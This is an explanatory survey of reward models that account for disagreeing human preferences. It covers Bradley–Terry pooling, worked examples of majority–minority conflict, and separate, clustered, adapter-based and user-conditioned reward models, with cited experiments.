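# Reward models that take into account whose preferences they represent: separate, conditioned, multi-head, mixture and latent-variable designs compared

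## What does an ordinary reward model learn from people who disagree?

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's answer a numerical score predicting how much people would like it. Companies use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can also pick the best of several answers before the user sees any. In both uses, the score replaces a human judge, who could never read that many answers.

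A reward model learns to score answers from human choices. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. The two answers and the label form a preference pair, and the model learns from thousands of these pairs. But people choose differently. For example, one wants a long explanation and another wants two lines. An ordinary reward model has no input that identifies who made each choice, so it merges all these judgements into one score. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built reward models that can score the same answer differently for different people. These designs differ in how much data they need, how much training on one group's choices worsens the scores for another group, and whether they capture the preferences of small groups at all.

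### From choices to scores

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of the last phase of training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Lambert says it is mainly used to teach style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

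The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means either option is equally likely to be chosen, a gap of 1 means the higher-reward option has a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 means it has a 90% chance. Conversely, a choice rate of $p$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

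Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For $N$ pairs, with $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance, and 2.30 if the model gave that answer a 10% chance. These figures are in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The baseline is a model that gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance, which has a loss of 0.69 per pair.

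The formula allows for inconsistent choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of a judge who adds a fresh random error to each answer's fixed reward and picks the answer with the larger total. This reasonably describes one person who wavers, but not two people who consistently want opposite things. When their choices are combined in one dataset without names, the formula can only represent their disagreement as random error.

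### A pair that divides two groups

Suppose two groups of users choose between two answers to the same prompt. Group A, 70% of the users, chooses answer 1 with probability 0.9. Group B, the other 30%, chooses it with probability 0.1. The true reward gap between answer 1 and answer 2 is about +2.2 for A and −2.2 for B, so their preferences are equally strong but opposite.

A pooled reward model is a single reward model trained on everyone's pairs, with no information about who made each choice. From this pair, it learns only the overall rate at which people choose answer 1, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The gap that minimises the loss is therefore ln(0.66/0.34), which is coincidentally also about 0.66. This gap has the same sign as group A's, so the model gives the higher score to the answer that group B rejects nine times in ten. Its size matches a weak preference for answer 1, but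 everyone in this population strongly prefers one answer or the other.

The best average loss the pooled model can reach on this pair is 0.64 nats, barely better than the 0.69 from a coin toss. A model that receives the group as an input can predict 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which lowers the loss to 0.33. The pooled model's loss is 0.48 on group A's choices and 1.01 on group B's, so it predicts group B's choices worse than a coin toss would.

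More data of the same kind would not close the gap. A million further choices from the same mixture would only make the estimate of 0.66 more precise. A larger neural network would not help either, because the model has no input about who is choosing.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a paper that proposes a mixture-based reward model, prove a general version of this. They assume $K$ groups, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model and supplies at least a share $\rho$ of the choices on every prompt. Whatever reward function $r$ a single model uses, its loss obeys

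$$L(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar p_1,\dots,\bar p_K)\big] + H.$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is group $k$'s probability of choosing the first answer, averaged over the answer pairs for a prompt, and $H$ is the loss that remains even when the model is given the group. For the example pair, $\rho$ is 0.3, $K$ is 2, the variance is 0.16 and $H$ is 0.33, so the lower bound is 0.52. The true minimum is 0.64, so the bound holds but is quite loose.

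The theorem's bound can be even looser over many pairs, because it averages each group's probabilities before comparing the groups. If A and B disagree in one direction on half the pairs and in the other direction on the rest, the averages coincide and the variance term vanishes. An earlier line of the proof gives the exact excess loss of a single model, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probabilities are) between each group's real choice rate and the model's prediction. On the example pair, the excess is 0.641 − 0.325 = 0.316 nats. The excess is zero only when all groups have the same choice rate on every pair.

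With three or more answers, a pooled model may not even reproduce the pooled choice rates. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models match no single Bradley–Terry model. We can see why by adding an answer 3 to the example. If group A prefers 2 to 3 exactly as strongly as it prefers 1 to 2, and group B again has the reverse preferences, the pooled rate for 2 over 3 is also 0.66. Reward gaps add up, so a model that fits both rates must put a gap of 1.33 between answers 1 and 3 and predict that 79% of people choose answer 1 over answer 3. The real figure is just under 70%, made up of nearly everyone in A and almost nobody in B.

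### Which answer comes out on top

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the model, such as who made the choice. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random person prefers it to another answer, so it depends on how often people prefer the answer and gives little weight to how much they care.

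Their example is an assistant for college applicants whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to give that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it.

Shirali and colleagues give a similar numerical example. Nine in ten users assign two answers rewards of 0.5 and 1, while the tenth, who finds the second answer offensive, assigns 0.5 and −10. The first answer has the higher average reward, at 0.5 against −0.1, but the second has the higher Borda count, at 0.53 against 0.47.

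They also found that the ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center opinion-survey questions, they varied how often each option came up for comparison, and the Borda ranking changed for 306 of the questions. They mainly study a method that trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they note that similar conclusions apply to RLHF.

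### Disputed pairs in real data

In the arithmetic above, disagreement shrinks the reward gap from 2.2 to 0.66. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether developers can detect disagreement in real reward models by looking for small gaps, and found that they cannot.

The researchers used two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five judges each. Excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight, the judges disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that most stemmed from length, format, technical level or a prompt that could be read in two ways. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements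 in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

They then trained Bradley–Terry models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. One version was trained on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, on pairs it had not seen in training.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
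|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Judges agree on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Judges disagree | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Judges disagree strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models react to ties, but far less to disputes. On MultiPref, the majority-label model is slightly more decisive where the judges disagree than where they agree, while HelpSteer2 shows a modest drop. The subsets contain only 69 to 298 pairs, so differences in the third decimal place are not meaningful. A small reward gap was slightly worse than guessing at detecting strong disputes, with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a disputed pair above an agreed one) between 0.44 and 0.49 across both datasets.

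Majority labels explain part of this, since they discard the dissent before training begins. The result of training on all labels is more surprising. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps should shrink on disputed pairs in particular, but on MultiPref they shrank by about the same amount everywhere. This is probably because the reward model scores a new pair from its text alone, and a long, heavily formatted answer that half the judges dislike looks much like one they all like.

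### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same 2023 paper. Under distributional preference learning, the model outputs a whole distribution of possible rewards for each answer. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability of choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

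where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed grid of reward values. In both, a wide distribution is a sign that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer.

They tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When the two parts are mixed, the model has no information about which criterion each judge used. The method detected this gap, because the share of variation in reward that the text explained fell to 0.53 on the mixed data, against 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate parts.

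The spread also helped the grid version avoid harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The grid version did so for 32% of the prompts when it scored each answer by the mean of its distribution, but for 13% when it used the bottom end. With bottom-end scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

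Later work kept the idea but changed much of the method. Zhang and colleagues found that the original bell-curve training predicted only 53% of individual choices on MultiPref, compared with about 65% for Bradley–Terry models. Their variant, which also learns from ties and the strength of each preference, matched Bradley–Terry on accuracy and reached an AUROC of 0.62 for identifying strong disputes.

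Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no predicted choice. In the 70/30 example, a mean gap of 0.41 with a combined spread of 1 yields the observed 66%, and so does a gap of 4.1 with a spread of 10. They add two coarse labels per answer, recording whether it passes a low threshold and a high threshold, and prove that these labels determine both the means and the standard deviations. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) questions the assumption of a bell curve, because human ratings of one answer often fall into clusters or opposite camps. Its model more often predicts several peaks where people disagree more.

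Even if the model predicted the spread of rewards perfectly, it would not serve group B any better. For answer 1, the spread would have two peaks, one with 70% of the weight and one with 30%, and the model would return the same two peaks for users in A and B. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot accurately predict it for a particular user.

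Anonymous choice data is not enough to determine how preferences are distributed among people. A 66% choice rate for answer 1 fits the 70/30 population, but it fits equally well a population in which everyone picks answer 1 about two times in three, or one in which 66% always pick it and 34% never do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same anonymous choice rates. They train a small set of reward models whose votes match the human split on each pair, without claiming that any one model represents an actual group.

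Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods cannot recover from anonymous choices how much reward gaps vary between people, but that linking two choices by the same person is enough to estimate it. In the example, asking each person about the pair twice distinguishes the two populations. In the 70/30 population, a person picks answer 1 both times with probability 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. If everyone picks answer 1 with probability 0.66 each time, that probability is 0.44.

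### Five ways to keep people apart

The five main designs for reward models that represent different people either take in the missing information or try to reconstruct it. The simplest is a separate reward model for each group, trained only on that group's pairs. A conditioned model is a single model that also takes information about the user or group as input, so the same answer can get different scores. A multi-head model shares the layers that process the answer but gives each group or user its own last layer, called a head, which turns the answer's features into a score. A mixture model fits a few typical preference patterns to the choices and estimates which apply to each user or prompt. A latent-variable model, such as the one Poddar and colleagues built, infers an unobserved quantity describing the user from a few of that user's earlier choices and feeds it to the reward model.

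If they worked perfectly, all five designs would return a gap of +2.2 for group A and −2.2 for group B. That is enough for a chatbot that can identify its user's group and answer each person differently. When everyone must get the same answer, somebody has to decide whether 70% outvotes 30%, or whether strength of feeling or the protection of a small group should also count. Shirali and colleagues call this a social and policy question. Developers who train a pooled reward model settle it with the Borda count by default, possibly without realizing that they are making this decision.

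## When is it worth training a separate reward model for each group?

In the simplest of the five designs, developers split the preference pairs by group or by individual user and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each part. In the 70/30 example, group B's model reaches the correct reward gap of −2.2 however large group A is.

Separate reward models rule out interference, the loss of accuracy for one group caused by training the same parameters on another group's choices. The models share no trained parameters, so a developer can double or delete group A's data without changing group B's scores.

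Training a separate reward model for each group takes more data, because each model also has to learn what the groups agree on. If groups A and B both prefer correct answers to wrong ones, group B's model must still learn this from group B's preference pairs alone. Storage also grows with the number of groups. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred of them take up about 1.6 terabytes. The developer also has to know which group a user belongs to before choosing a model to score the answers.

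### How many pairs a group needs

A rough break-even point comes from the simplest kind of reward model, which multiplies $d$ fixed features of an answer by $d$ learned weights. If group $g$ supplies $N_g$ pairs, a standard approximation in statistics puts the cost of estimating the weights at about $d/(2N_g)$ nats of extra loss per new pair. A pooled model has more data, but no amount of it removes the excess loss described earlier, which for group $g$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_g$. Ignoring the pooled model's own estimation error, the separate model is better when

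$$N_g > \frac{d}{2D_g}.$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and, on every pair, a group chooses answer 1 with probability 60% where the pooled model predicts 66%. Then $D_g$ is 0.008, and the group needs about 64,000 pairs before a separate model helps. Group B in the running example is much further from the pooled prediction, with a $D_g$ of 0.69, so a few thousand pairs are more than enough. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model and don't follow the formula exactly, but the same trade-off applies.

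*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) gives a related bound for linear rewards. The bound on the error in a separate model's weights shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs from that group. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is ten times as wide as with the whole dataset.

### Finding the groups and serving the worst-off one

Developers often know which person made each choice but not which group that person belongs to. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a way to find the groups and train the separate models at the same time. They fix the number of clusters in advance and start with one reward model for each. Every model then scores every person's past choices, and person $h$ joins the cluster whose model makes those choices most probable:

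$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{i \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x_i,y_i^+) - r_u(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $D_h$ is the set of pairs that $h$ judged. Next, each model trains on the pairs from its current members. The two steps repeat until the process settles.

Several choices per person make the assignment much more reliable. In the running example, even if both models were perfect, 10% of people would be assigned to the wrong cluster based on a single choice, compared with about 3% based on three choices on similar pairs. Each person belongs wholly to one cluster, whereas the mixture models discussed later allow partial membership.

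The last stage trains a single chatbot for everyone. At each step, the algorithm estimates the average reward that each cluster's model gives the chatbot's current answers, then adjusts the chatbot to raise the lowest average, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Maximizing the minimum follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. Comparing clusters this way requires rewards on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide because it determines only the differences between rewards.

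### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra models with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Write $\eta_u$ for group $u$'s share of the choices. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much further $u$'s choice probabilities lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do. If rewards are linear in features of length at most $D$, the pooled weights $\phi^*$ and the group's true weights $\phi_u^*$ satisfy

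$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their choice rates, which is 0.8 in the running example. The numerator is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for group B and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for group A. These equal the distances from the pooled rate of 0.66 to the groups' own rates of 0.1 and 0.9. A further theorem shows that a chatbot trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best possible chatbot for group $u$ by an amount that grows as $\varepsilon$ rises and as the group's share shrinks.

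"Impossibility" is a strong word for a theorem that rules out a perfect fit for every group but does not show that the loss is large in practice. MaxMin training does not remove the conflict between groups, because it still produces one chatbot for everyone and only changes whose loss the training is meant to limit.

### What happened to the minority in the experiments

In Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, which is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive reviews that were too long when trained on the pooled reward, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin.

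The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 play users with opposite preferences. Each of the two groups had 30 training users, and after four rounds the clustering had placed all 60 correctly. The researchers also trained pooled reward models on increasingly unequal mixtures. The table gives results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the pooled reward model predicted correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's.

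| Training | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to push the pooled model's accuracy on the smaller group below chance. The win rates are less convincing. MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1, not at 10:1, which cuts its lead for group 2 from 15 points to 8. On the other two pairs of groups, the corresponding leads were 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 7 points. The experiment shows that clustering can recover sharply opposed groups,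 but it is weak evidence that the resulting chatbot is better than one trained on balanced pooled data.

Mukherjee and colleagues reran the film-review experiment with the minority also making up a small share of the separate models' training data. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results came close to the majority's. They also built a version in which the groups' models share a learned layer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the simulated majority preferred short, correct solutions and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score for the resulting chatbots. Training on the true rewards gave a score of 0.415.

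| Minority share | Separate models | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Separate models did better than the shared layer once the minority supplied 15% of the data, and worse below that. The exact crossover is uncertain, since the separate models scored higher at 1% than at 5%. It also depends on the task. With film reviews, where both groups valued brevity, the shared layer did better at every share from 1% to 20%. Any percentage threshold is specific to one dataset, because a group's accuracy depends on how many pairs it has. A group with 2% of a dataset ten times as large should get about the same accuracy as a group with 20% of this one.

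With enough data, a separate reward model can be trained for each user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *When Personalization Meets Reality* and found that one model per user was a strong baseline and captured the preferences of a minority user whom the pooled model missed. But when they took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices from two synthetic datasets, its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Accuracy stayed roughly stable after fine-tuning on a dataset of real people's choices between summaries, where users disagreed less. The drop is likely because one user's preference pairs contain few examples that reinforce what the model had learned before.

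### Small adapters on a shared base

Groups can avoid storing whole models by sharing a base model that stays frozen. Each group then trains only a small add-on, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, group $g$ uses

$$W_g = W + B_g A_g,$$

where $B_g$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns, $A_g$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and the rank $k$ is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 16 has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A server can keep one copy of the base in memory and swap adapters. Since the base is frozen, one group's training still cannot change another group's scores.

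*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives all users the same $B$ and each user a private $A$. In their analysis, this lowers the number of pairs each user must supply, but it introduces a permanent error if users' preferences do not fit into $k$ shared directions. Most of the reduction in parameters per user comes from the low rank, though. For a square matrix, sharing $B$ can at most halve each user's adapter parameters, while moving from full training to a rank-16 adapter cuts the parameters per user 128-fold in the example above.

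They tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, using the five people who had judged the most pairs. Each supplied 5,373 training pairs. With Llama-3 8B as the base model, the best partly shared version correctly predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method they tried. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Partial sharing beat both a private adapter for each person and one adapter for all five. The margins are unsurprisingly small because these five people rarely disagree. Dong and colleagues selected TL;DR judges in the same way and found that each agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of the pairs.

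The best versions in Liu and colleagues' test began with some training on everyone's pairs, which helps users with little data but gives up part of the isolation. *PAFO* (2026) similarly fine-tunes a whole model as a minority specialist, starting from the pooled model, and later combines the specialists. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that when groups are unequal in size, the shared starting model favours the majority's preferences, so a minority user's adapter has to change more with less data. For language models rather than reward models, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reduces the private part to a short list of numbers that controls shared adapter components.

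### Where to draw the boundaries

All of this assumes that the groups are worth separating. Age and gender, which developers often think of first, may be poor guides to what someone wants from a chatbot. Suppose a quarter of the users in the running example are under 30, and 60% of them belong to group B, compared with 20% of older users. Group B is still 30% of the population. Separate models for the two age groups would lower the average loss from 0.641 to 0.600 nats, whereas models for the true groups would lower it to 0.325. The age split would therefore achieve only 13% of the possible reduction, even though younger users are three times as likely to belong to group B. Half of group B is over 30 and would still get a model that favours answer 1.

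Tests with real people also suggest only a loose connection between group membership and preferences. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on fairness judgements from different demographic groups. The classifiers differed significantly by gender, race and age, but showed no clear tendency to perform best on the group whose judgements they were trained on. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. *PEBS* (2026) describes the pooled model as fitting an average rater who corresponds to no individual. A group model can have the same problem on a smaller scale. As a check, the paper suggests fitting a correction for each user and measuring how much of the variation lies between demographic groups rather than within them.

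Dividing people into finer groups reduces the variation within each group but soon leaves few people in each. Six traits with three values each define 729 combinations. Even PRISM, an unusually detailed dataset with about 1,500 participants, would have only about two people per combination on average.

Clustering people by their choices avoids asking for their ethnicity or religion, which they may not want to disclose. But the system can't place new users until they have made some choices, and the clusters may differ only slightly. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 TL;DR judges into two clusters and trained a model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for the pooled model. All three accuracies are close to chance and far below what Liu and colleagues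 reached on the same dataset with larger models, so they provide little evidence either way about whether the clusters were real.

Demographic labels have a different advantage in that outsiders can understand and check them. A regulator can ask how accurately a reward model predicts the choices of women over 60, but people in "cluster 2" can't recognise themselves as members and complain. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which examines whose opinions reward models favour, relies on datasets with demographic information, which are scarce. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that PRISM records traits such as age, gender and education, but Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data does not. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) argues that the lack of such labels makes fair representation hard to study or enforce in most datasets.

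Developers can group people one way for training and another way for auditing. They can train on clusters of people who make similar choices, then use labels from volunteers to measure held-out accuracy for each named community. If accuracy is low for a community because its members are scattered across clusters that don't suit them, the audit will show it, even though no model was built for that community.

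## Can one model be told in its input whose preferences to apply?

A conditioned model has an extra input $u$ about the person choosing, so the reward becomes $r(x,y,u)$, while the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. One model trains on everyone's pairs, so it has to learn only once what groups A and B agree on, but interference between the groups is possible again.

The extra input helps only if it changes how the model compares two answers. If it adds a constant for each user, so that $r(x,y,u) = r(x,y) + c(u)$, the constant cancels in the comparison and the model makes the same predictions as a pooled model. Researchers have supplied $u$ as an identifier, a learned list of numbers, a description in words, or a record of the user's past choices.

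### An identifier in the prompt

The simplest method is to write a label such as "user 17" or "group B" in front of the prompt and train the whole reward model on preference pairs that carry these labels. The model has to learn what user 17 likes from that user's pairs. It will still return a score for a new "user 18", but the label will have no learned meaning because it appeared in no training pair. With group labels, a new user can take an existing label if the developer knows which group the user belongs to.

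In Dong and colleagues' comparison, this method failed on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset with six simulated users whose preferences about expertise, level of detail and style are deliberately opposed. On 98% of the pairs, at least 30% of the users disagreed with the majority. The model did not learn to distinguish the users, and training on more pairs did not raise its accuracy.

The researchers blame how strongly the users disagreed. However, a model with learned user embeddings did learn the preferences of the same six users, so the form of the input is probably part of the problem. "User 3" and "user 4" are almost identical inputs for a pretrained language model, and a short label can easily have little effect when a long prompt and answer follow it.

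### Learned user embeddings

A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents one user and is trained along with the rest of the model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses user embeddings in a framework called P-RLHF. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector before processing it. P-RLHF places a few extra vectors, usually ten, in front of the prompt to represent the user. In GPT-J 6B, where each vector has 4,096 dimensions, ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers per user.

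Each user's embedding is the sum of a shared part and a personal offset, $e_i = e_0 + o_i$. The shared part $e_0$ also serves as the embedding of a generic user, $u_0$, about whom the model knows nothing. The reward model minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha \ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+,u_i)-r(x_i,y_i^-,u_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+,u_0)-r(x_i,y_i^-,u_0)\big)\Big].$$

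Every pair therefore counts twice, once under the name of the user who made the choice and once under the generic user's name. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. At $\alpha = 0$ only the generic term remains, which is equivalent to pooled training.

The generic term trains the model to predict from $e_0$ alone, as it must for a new user. Its scores for new users could otherwise be erratic. Training with this term makes the generic user's scores approach those of a pooled model, so a new user from group B would start with the majority's ranking.

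Li and colleagues tested the idea on the ten people who had judged the most TL;DR summaries, but replaced their real choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter one. The researchers trained the chatbot directly on the pairs and calculated each summary's implied reward from how training had changed its probability. The table shows how often the chosen summary had the higher implied reward.

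| Model | Majority workers | Minority workers | Workers not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Embedding per worker, α = 0.5 | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Same, without the generic term (α = 1) | 92.4% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Same, without the shared part $e_0$ | 87.1% | 92.0% | 54.8% |
| Weighted sums of 5 shared embeddings | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Weighted sums of 2 shared embeddings | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

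The embeddings recovered the minority's preference almost completely. Dropping the generic term slightly improved accuracy for known workers. It also made accuracy for new workers swing widely during training, though it ended at a similar level. No version improved accuracy for new workers, which is unsurprising because the generic embedding favours longer summaries and 36% of the new comparisons came from people simulated to prefer shorter ones.

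The last two rows come from a variant that uses fewer resources, in which each user's embedding is a weighted sum of a few shared ones. Its accuracy for the minority was close to chance and varied greatly between workers. Two shared embeddings should be enough to represent two opposite preferences, so the problem was probably in the training rather than the number of embeddings.

Simulated preferences about length are an easy test, since the model can read the length of a summary directly. For the three workers who always chose the shorter summary, the resulting chatbot produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always wants the shorter one, but a real person who made the same choices would presumably still want a summary.

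A developer has to collect preference pairs from a new user and train a new offset to serve that user better than the generic embedding can. P-RLHF can place the new user's written description next to the generic embedding, which partly makes up for the missing pairs. The paper also outlines a version in which the user's vector replaces the last layer of the reward model, which turns the conditioned model into a multi-head one.

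### A description in words

A developer can put a description of a user's preferences, such as "wants short answers without jargon", in the prompt of an existing reward model without training anything, because language models can already interpret such text. This method can be used for a new user as soon as someone writes the description, but the result depends on whether the description is accurate and whether the model follows it.

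Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate these two sources of error. Let $c$ be the true context, meaning the user's identity, goals or criteria, and let $\hat c$ be the context the model receives. Write $\Delta_c$ for the true reward gap in context $c$ and $\hat\Delta_c$ for the model's prediction. Then

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|.$$

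The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the correct description. The second is how much a wrong description changes its prediction. Suppose a model predicts both groups in the running example perfectly, but the developer describes a member of group B as a member of A. Then the first term is 0 and the second is 4.4, the distance between −2.2 and +2.2.

A more specific description makes the first term smaller but is harder to get right. At the extreme, the description would be "this user prefers answer 1", which makes prediction trivial but requires whoever writes the description to work out the preference themselves.

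To measure the first term, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preference depends on the context. Each prompt comes with two contexts and two answers, and the better answer under one context is the worse one under the other. For example, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay should cover nutritional and historical facts under one context, and the economic impact on the food industry under the other. A model that ignores the context can only score 50%.

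A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral had an accuracy of 51.0% without context. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the prompt included a one-sentence criterion, and 74.9% when it described the user's situation and left the criterion implicit. Fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples, including ordinary preference pairs, raised accuracy to 98.5% with the stated criterion and 96.2% with the user's situation. The gain partly carried over to a dataset built by another team, where accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%.

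Models follow a description less reliably when it conflicts with how they usually rate answers. The researchers took real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed the instruction would match the original choices far less than half the time. The Mistral reward model matched 77.6% of the choices without the instruction and 64.8% with it. With the instruction, the fine-tuned version matched 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo matched 39.3%. The instruction is artificial, but the results suggest that conditioning on text may be weakest for people whose tastes go against the norm.

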